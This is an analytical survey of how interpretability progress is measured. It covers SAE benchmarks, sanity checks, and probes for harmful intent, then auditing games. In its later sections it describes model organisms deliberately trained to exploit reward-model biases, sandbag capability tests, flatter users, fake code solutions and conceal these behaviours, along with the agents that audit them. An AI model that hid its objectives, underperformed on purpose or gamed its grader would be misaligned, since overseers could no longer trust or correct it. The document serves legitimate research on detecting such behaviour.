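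A *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers produced a much lower count. It identified 4,046 invented references between January 2023 and February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for a single month in the same archive, PubMed Central. The audit checked suspect references individually and relied on identifiers that many invented references may lack, while Zhao's team estimated the number statistically from a sample. The true number is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise. In the audit, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

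Invented references have appeared in papers at conferences where interpretability researchers publish. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language technology conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and most were from 2025.

Peer review catches few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Almost all the papers the *Lancet* audit flagged also remain uncorrected, its lead author told ThePrint.

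The effect on who gets credit may matter more than the fake titles. When an invented reference named a real author, that author had on average 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. Zhao's team takes this as tentative evidence that AI tools recommend people who are already famous. If so, citation counts will increasingly measure earlier fame, even when every reference is real.

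### What the reform statements recommend

Three statements from the 2010s set out how institutions should use research metrics. One is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which scientists and journal editors drafted in 2012. It mainly criticizes the use of the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. DORA recommends that institutions not use the impact factor to judge individual papers or people, because a few highly cited papers can account for most of a journal's average. It also recommends that funders give credit for datasets and software, and consider influence on policy and practice. This advice suits interpretability well, since much of the field's output is code and informal posts.

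The first of the Leiden Manifesto's ten principles (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. Others tell evaluators to measure research against its own mission, adjust for differences between fields and let researchers check the data about themselves. The manifesto also warns against false precision and asks evaluators to expect any indicator to change behaviour. It recommends using several indicators and revising them regularly, which makes each one less attractive to game.

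*The Metric Tide*, a 2015 report by Wilsdon and colleagues for England's higher education funding council, examined whether metrics could replace peer review in Britain's national research assessment. It compared a range of metrics with the scores that expert panels gave individual papers. The metrics matched the scores too poorly to replace peer review, so the report recommended using them only to support the panels.

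### The case for metrics

Metrics have to be compared with the realistic alternative, peer review, which the NeurIPS experiments show is noisy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers are also kinder to a paper when a well-known author's name is attached. Peer review is subject to fraud as well, including "review mills" that write fake reports. Citation counts at least use public data, so a researcher who loses a grant because of them can check the numbers.

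Metrics work better for groups of papers than for single papers. Suppose each paper's score equals its laboratory's true quality plus independent noise, where quality averages zero across laboratories and has the same variance as the noise. If one paper scores 3, the best estimate of the laboratory's quality is 1.5. If 25 papers average 3, the noise in that average has 25 times less variance, and the best estimate is about 2.9.

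Traag and Waltman made a similar argument against *The Metric Tide* in 2019. The national assessment existed to judge institutions, they said, so metrics should be compared with peer review at the level of institutions too. When they did this, they found that the two agreed fairly well in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

Averaging over many papers removes only the errors that differ from paper to paper. If a laboratory inflates the citations of every paper by the same amount, its average rises by that amount too. Its average is also inflated if all its papers are on a fashionable topic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests combining several measures of the same goal, which could help if their errors are unrelated. Citations, conference acceptances and workshop attendance probably share many errors, because all of them rise when a topic becomes popular.

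Experts may also judge better when the question is narrower. The researchers who bet on the replications predicted well which findings would hold up, while more-cited findings were, if anything, less likely to do so. The researchers had to forecast the result of one specific experiment and stood to lose money if they were wrong. A funder could ask reviewers of interpretability proposals for similar forecasts, such as whether an independent team will be able to repeat a result, and record who turns out to be right.

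## Benchmarks for explanations and comparisons with simpler methods

Papers that introduce a new interpretability method usually report an automatically computed score, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations. A funder needs to know whether a method with a better score is better at something useful, and whether a much simpler method would have scored just as well.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

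Anyone who trains an SAE has to trade accuracy against simplicity, because a dictionary that may use more features at once can copy the activations more closely. Researchers measure accuracy with explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − mean(h)‖²

Here h and ĥ are again the original and reconstructed activations, and E is an average over many inputs. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. L0, the average number of features active at once, measures simplicity. It is usually between 20 and 200 in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features.

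Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the model and see how well the model still predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define this score as

loss recovered = (loss with SAE − loss with zeros) ÷ (original loss − loss with zeros)

where loss is the model's prediction error and "zeros" means deleting the activations altogether. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the SAE raises it to 2.5, and deleting the activations raises it to 12. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, which sounds nearly perfect.

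Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such figures hide serious damage, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao replied that using a model with a layer's activations set to zero as the baseline gives misleadingly high numbers. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

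An SAE can score very well on reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but it would only be a lookup table.

Feature absorption is a more common problem. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. This happens because training for sparsity favors using one feature for a word over using two. A company that used a "dangerous request" feature as an alarm could miss some dangerous requests for the same reason, and neither explained variance nor L0 would reveal the gap.

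### Ratings of feature descriptions

Researchers rate thousands of features by having a language model describe each one and then test its description. In the version Karvonen and colleagues adopted, the model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

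An explanation's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons, or individual processing units, in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of text, and the score measured how well the guesses matched the neuron's actual responses. About 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, and 0.06% scored above 0.9. When the researchers tested only on randomly chosen text, leaving out the passages that activated each neuron most, the share above 0.7 fell to 0.2%.

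A vague description can also do well if the test is easy. For example, "text about science" is enough to tell passages about enzymes from random web pages, but not from passages about proteins. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated ratings often don't distinguish between SAE designs.

### Faithfulness and completeness of circuits

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. To test it, they replaced the output of the other heads with averages and measured how strongly the model preferred "Mary" to "John". The preference averaged 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the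 circuit alone, so the circuit was 87% faithful.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses, such as backup components that take over when others fail. Wang's team removed the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the full model M. If C is complete, then for every K

score(C without K) ≈ score(M without K)

This is a harder test because researchers cannot try every set K, and a search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed noticeably.

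Both scores depend on how the researcher removes components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's faithfulness could change a lot with apparently minor choices, such as whether to replace a component's output with its average or with its output on another prompt. Two papers that report 87% and 95% may therefore differ only in how they removed components.

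### What share of neurons is legible

The share of a model's parts that people can explain seems to be the most direct measure of understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published an essay that started a public dispute about this share.

Most researchers had come to believe that individual neurons are hard to interpret because models store more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. This idea, called superposition, is the main reason for using SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the best-known evidence for superposition. A neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI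 models may be easier to understand* (2026).

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay compares these figures with the 1.7% from 2023, which Cammarata helped produce.

The two percentages come from different models and tests and count different things, so the gap between them does not measure progress. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two single-job poles, and many of those neurons would still do two different jobs, one for each sign.

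The share also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs, but someone who watched it develop during training could reasonably count one.

The result also depends on whether weak responses are included. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples where Cammarata looked closely and counted only strong responses, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures rose to about 97%. Cammarata acknowledges all this, and includes a single number because early readers felt lost without one, but warns against optimising it.

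Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about what counts as one concept. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised blocks, or experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge using these descriptions distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

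A more demanding test deleted a neuron's activations and replaced them with values that a model predicted from the description. In the range where neurons respond strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is better evidence than the 95%, because it tested whether the predicted values could replace the real activations inside the network being studied. It is weaker evidence about weak responses, but deleting those had only a small effect, which suggests that they matter less.

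The 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire kept 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts but left an additional, always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

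The group also tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needed to stay within a 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models therefore look easier to understand when judged by the share of neurons, but harder when judged by the number. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

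These numbers help explain how researchers can disagree so widely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That could be true even if 90% of neurons had good descriptions, because describing each neuron does not explain how 286,000 of them combine to produce a refusal. Potts called the post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

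Safety also depends on rare cases, which barely affect an average over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. If 2% of neurons remain unexplained, a funder would want to know whether they are a random 2% or the ones that activate when a model deceives someone.

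The answer also has commercial value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. This interest is a reason for outsiders to repeat the count under rules fixed in advance, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

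### Sanity checks

A sanity check applies an interpretability method where there is little or nothing to find. If the method scores as well on a randomised model as on a trained one, its score is not evidence that it has found anything the trained model learned.

The best-known early example concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The classifier could no longer recognise anything, so its maps should have changed completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the higher layers had random weights. These methods mostly traced the edges in the image, which people found convincing because objects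 have edges. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did something similar for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings the automated ratings and reconstruction scores were similar. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a neat feature for "boat" that comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned. The trained models did have more abstract features, which responded to a wider variety of words, but the usual scores did not reflect this.

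In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE and left the language model intact. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. One version had a fixed random encoder, and another had fixed random decoder directions. In a third, each decoder direction started at random and had to stay close to where it began. They tested all three versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

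| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated rating of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the SAEs in the middle column were only partly random. The rule for the third version required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity with an unrelated target from 0 to 0.6. Some of these SAEs could therefore learn quite a lot. The result is strong evidence that the four scores are not enough to show that an SAE's features are the model's own, but weaker evidence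 that trained SAEs learn nothing.

The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and counted how many each SAE recovered. When all features were equally common, one popular design reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although explained variance was about 0.71.

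The SAEs found almost only the most common features. This is a problem for auditing, since a feature for deliberate deception is probably rare. But the test assumes that models combine many sparse features as the superposition hypothesis describes, which Cammarata disputes.

Circuit researchers often test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm by finding where it stores each of the algorithm's variables, swapping the stored values between two prompts, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) ran a sanity check on this test by applying it to a randomly initialised language model, which cannot do the Mary-and-John task. When they allowed arbitrarily complicated rules for locating the variables, the test still gave 100% accuracy on that task. A perfect score is therefore evidence that the model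 follows the algorithm only if the locating rule is too simple to compute the algorithm itself.

### Three benchmarks from 2025

Interpretability had few shared benchmarks until 2025, when separate teams released SAEBench, MIB and AxBench.

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Two were loss recovered and automated ratings. Two more checked whether single features matched known concepts and how much absorption occurred. The other four tested control. In one, researchers tried to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. In another, they tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge while leaving other knowledge alone. In the last two, they deleted features to see whether this removed one concept from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier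 of professions, without disturbing others.

Better scores on the standard measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably bring better results on the practical ones. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad features before specific ones, did slightly worse than its rivals on the standard measures, so researchers who looked only at those would have rejected it. But it was the best at separating concepts and came first on five of the eight measures overall. If the seven designs were equally good and the measures independent, some design would come first on at least five only about 1.6% of the time. The measures overlap, so the true probability is higher, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

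MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues (2025), has one track for finding circuits and one for finding variables. It uses four tasks, including simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and five models. To score a circuit-finding method, the researchers ask it for circuits of many sizes and calculate the faithfulness of each:

f(C) = (score(C) − score(∅)) ÷ (score(M) − score(∅))

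where ∅ is the model with every component removed. They then average over the sizes, so nobody can win by choosing a flattering one. The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep.

In the second track, methods had to locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer. The researchers checked each location by swapping values between prompts. A supervised method, which learns from examples where the variable's value is known, did best. SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations. Mueller's team still took the results as a sign of real progress, because the benchmark could show that some methods were clearly better than others.

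AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), is the only one of these benchmarks that used ordinary prompting as a main point of comparison. It covered 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. The detection task was to recognise text containing a concept. Taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept is about the simplest method available, and it scored an AUROC of about 0.94. SAEs scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

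In the steering task, a method had to make the model include a concept in its answer. A judge model gave each answer up to 2 points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, then combined the three scores so that a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Simply asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9. The team's new steering method scored about 0.54, and SAEs scored less than 0.2.

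Later work found that SAEs can steer models better than AxBench's results suggested. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that features that respond to a concept in the input often have little effect on what the model writes. Choosing features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better. The low SAE score in AxBench was therefore partly due to how the features were chosen. But even three times that score would be well below the score for prompting.

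Prompting's lead also depends on a cooperative user. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), several members of the AxBench team used prompting and steering to stop models from mentioning a concept while users tried to trick them into it. Their improved steering method withstood attacks that defeated a prompt. This test is more relevant to safety than the first AxBench ranking, so a funder who had read only that ranking would have drawn the wrong lesson.

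### Probes and SAEs at detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most discussed comparison of this kind, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tested whether SAEs helped with a real safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The researchers trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. They then tested the detectors on new requests of the same kind and on requests from different sources, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. The test on different sources matters more, because real attackers do not copy the training data.

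An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that the probe could use all the features together. It too generalised worse than a probe trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, so a better choice of features would not have fixed the problem.

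The result covers only one concept in one family of models, and the researchers had plenty of labelled examples, which is when a probe should do best. SAE features also helped the probes win by revealing misleading patterns in the dataset, which the team removed before the final comparison. Otherwise, the probes might have learned those patterns and failed on unfamiliar requests.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports this finding with a broader comparison of SAE-based and ordinary probes on 113 datasets. It tested conditions chosen because they might favour SAEs, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also expose misleading patterns in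 a dataset about as well as SAEs could. Partly because of results like these, DeepMind's team moved its effort away from basic SAE research.

### How comparisons mislead

The DeepMind result surprised many people because SAE papers had reported steady improvement. The improvement was real, but each paper mostly compared a new SAE with older SAEs. An SAE that detects 75% of harmful requests is better than one that detects 60%, but that improvement is no reason to use it if a probe that takes minutes to train already detects 95%.

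Comparisons within a family of methods are still useful to people who have already decided to use that family. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a new version, the J++ lens, reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. This helps a researcher choose a lens, but to decide whether to use one at all, they also need to compare it with a probe or with just asking the model.

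Baselines also need a fair test. Researchers who spend three months tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning a probe will probably beat the probe. The interpretability method can also be the one at a disadvantage, as it was in AxBench, where the SAE features were poorly chosen. The comparison is more informative when each method gets the same time, computing power and labelled data.

Selective reporting is another problem. Testing with eight measures, three dictionary sizes and five levels of sparsity gives a researcher 120 scores to choose from, and a new SAE with no real advantage would still beat its closest rival on about half of them. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing every SAE at several levels of sparsity, since many scores rise or fall with sparsity regardless of the design. Scores also vary between training runs.

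Even honest researchers can overfit a public benchmark. They try many versions of a method and keep the one that scores best, so part of its lead comes from quirks of the test questions. MIB keeps some of its test data private to reduce this, but that can't prevent the whole field from slowly overfitting to the few tasks that everyone measures. The Mary-and-John task has been a standard example since 2022, and a method that suits it may not suit a model planning an attack on a computer network.

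### Finding problems nobody has named

Defenders of SAEs and similar methods object that all these comparisons test the wrong skill. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues argue that models may use concepts unfamiliar to people, and that interpretability must be able to uncover them. They point to a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock face by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only after analysing the model's internals, so nobody would have trained a probe for it beforehand.

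Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results on detection and steering, but argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs are still valuable for suggesting hypotheses. Some of the same researchers had tested this on text such as news headlines and speeches in Congress, using SAE features to propose, for example, what distinguished headlines that attracted more clicks. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as asking language models to propose hypotheses directly, and used much less compute.

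This comparison with a serious alternative is good evidence for the reply. But the discoveries were about text written by people, and finding an unknown danger in a model is a different task. SAEs may not be the only method that could do it, since simpler methods found patterns similar to the misleading ones in DeepMind's dataset.

A method that has lost to simpler ones on every known task could still be good at discovery, but this defense needs testing, because it could also be made for a random list of neurons. A funder could test it by giving one team an SAE and another only the model's outputs, allowing both the same number of hours, and counting the confirmed problems each team reports. Researchers run such contests on models with planted flaws so that they can also check what each team missed.

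## Auditing games as a measure of progress

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a flaw in a model without being told what it is. A red team trains a model to have a known flaw, such as favouring one country's interests, and usually to deny having it. Researchers call a model like this a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. A blue team then gets the model, some tools and a deadline, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The score depends on whether the report matches the planted flaw.

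Unlike most tests of explanations, an auditing game has a correct answer. It also tests the auditor's whole job, so finding an SAE feature labelled "flattery" counts as a success only if it leads the auditor to the right conclusion.

Some games include harmless models, so a team that suspects every model does badly. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which some of five models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the blue team, which audited the models, classified only one of the five correctly. It classified two correctly once the rules let it retrain the models.

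### The hidden-objectives study

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the automated grader of its answers during training, even where the grader was wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to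 conceal that it was doing so. They kept the other five for testing. The model acted on those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than only the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit hidden information from the model.

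This result is good evidence that people with full access to a model can uncover a hidden aim. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and four teams are too few to separate their effects. Rerunning the game with different tools would help, but it would require new players because the original ones know the answer.

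### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent can play the same game hundreds of times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Researchers can then measure what a tool is worth:

value of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

This comparison is better than citations or adoption for attributing progress to a tool, because only the tool changes while the agent, the model and the time allowed stay the same.

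Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced three agents that audit models. The first, an investigator with chat, data-search and interpretability tools, solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each target model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

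The researchers found that interpretability tools and data search were the key to winning the hidden-objective game. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional Oxford documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents, and an auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

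Agents are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Anthropic notes that they sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor. The researchers also had only one game of this kind, and used it both to improve and to score the investigator.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, so that tools could be tested on more than one. They trained each model, a copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour through example conversations in some models and through documents describing it in others. They also trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training taught evasive answers, and the stricter version also penalised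 confessions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
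| Chat, plus batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, then collect the target's responses without examining its internals. Five other tools used the internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). These five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

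Averages hide some large effects. One model argued against AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it noticed in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It noticed in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch tools. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

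A tool can also score badly because the agent uses it badly or not at all. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave agents the basic text-completion tool, the agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs. In another case, a model faked solutions to programming problems it could not solve. The SAE's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw. The success rate therefore depends on both the tool and the agent, and it can rise from one year to the next because the agent got smarter, even if interpretability has not improved.

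Results also depend on how a tool is tuned. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty did worse than using no tool, partly because it produced confessions to flaws the models did not have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new version of the tool that uses a different steering method and different examples to find the honesty direction. On the models trained on documents, it found 83–91% of the planted behaviours, against 35–39% for the original tool. The AuditBench result therefore applies to one implementation, not to steering in general. The new version has yet to be shown to work on the models trained on conversations, which are harder to audit.

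Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested small add-ons that train a model to report the behaviours it has learned. The adapters scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that paper. The revised AuditBench paper, however, reports 58% for its best tool. Sheshadri's team revised the paper after finding that some of the benchmark's models were writing the user's replies as well as their own. The team traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated its experiments. Someone would have to run both methods on the same version of the models to tell whether the adapters lead by six points or one.

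The scoring rule is also lenient. An agent wins if any of its ten guesses is right, and there is no penalty for wrong guesses. Wrong guesses would matter to a company that had to investigate all ten for every model.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the language model receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. A second copy receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the reconstruction error also used in SAEs, on the theory that only an informative description allows an accurate reconstruction. This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude.

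The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions also became more informative during training, according to five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The descriptions often included false details, such as quotations that were not in the text, and this did not improve with training. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many words and try to confirm them by other methods.

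Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of NLAs on the hidden-objective model. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

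This is some of the best evidence that a tool for reading a model's internals can help find a hidden aim. The NLA's own training data contained none of the fictional documents, so it could not have retrieved them from there. But it started as a copy of the model organism, which had learned about the fictional study, and the researchers think training the NLA brought out that knowledge. An auditor could train an NLA from a copy of a real model in the same way.

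Still, some of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They applied it at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it helps tools like the NLA.

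How much NLAs helped also depended on what else the agent could use. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents, they found the answer quickly and NLAs added nothing. The 12–15% isn't comparable to the 13% from 2025 because the two studies used different agents with different access.

### Counting models as well as runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs. If each run was on a different model, this is fairly good evidence about how the agent would do on other models of the same kind. The evidence is much weaker if the agent ran 20 times on each of five models, because some models are easier to audit than others, and a second run on the same model mostly repeats the first result.

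With m models and n runs on each, the variance of the measured success rate is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ (m × n)

where p is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which model the agent gets. If ρ is 1, every run on a given model has the same result.

With 100 models and one run on each, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0025. Its square root, the standard error, is 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range is about 40% to 60%. With five models, 20 runs on each and a ρ of 0.5, the variance is 10.5 times larger, so the 100 runs give about as much precision as ten independent ones. The standard error is then about 16 points and the range is roughly 18% to 82%.

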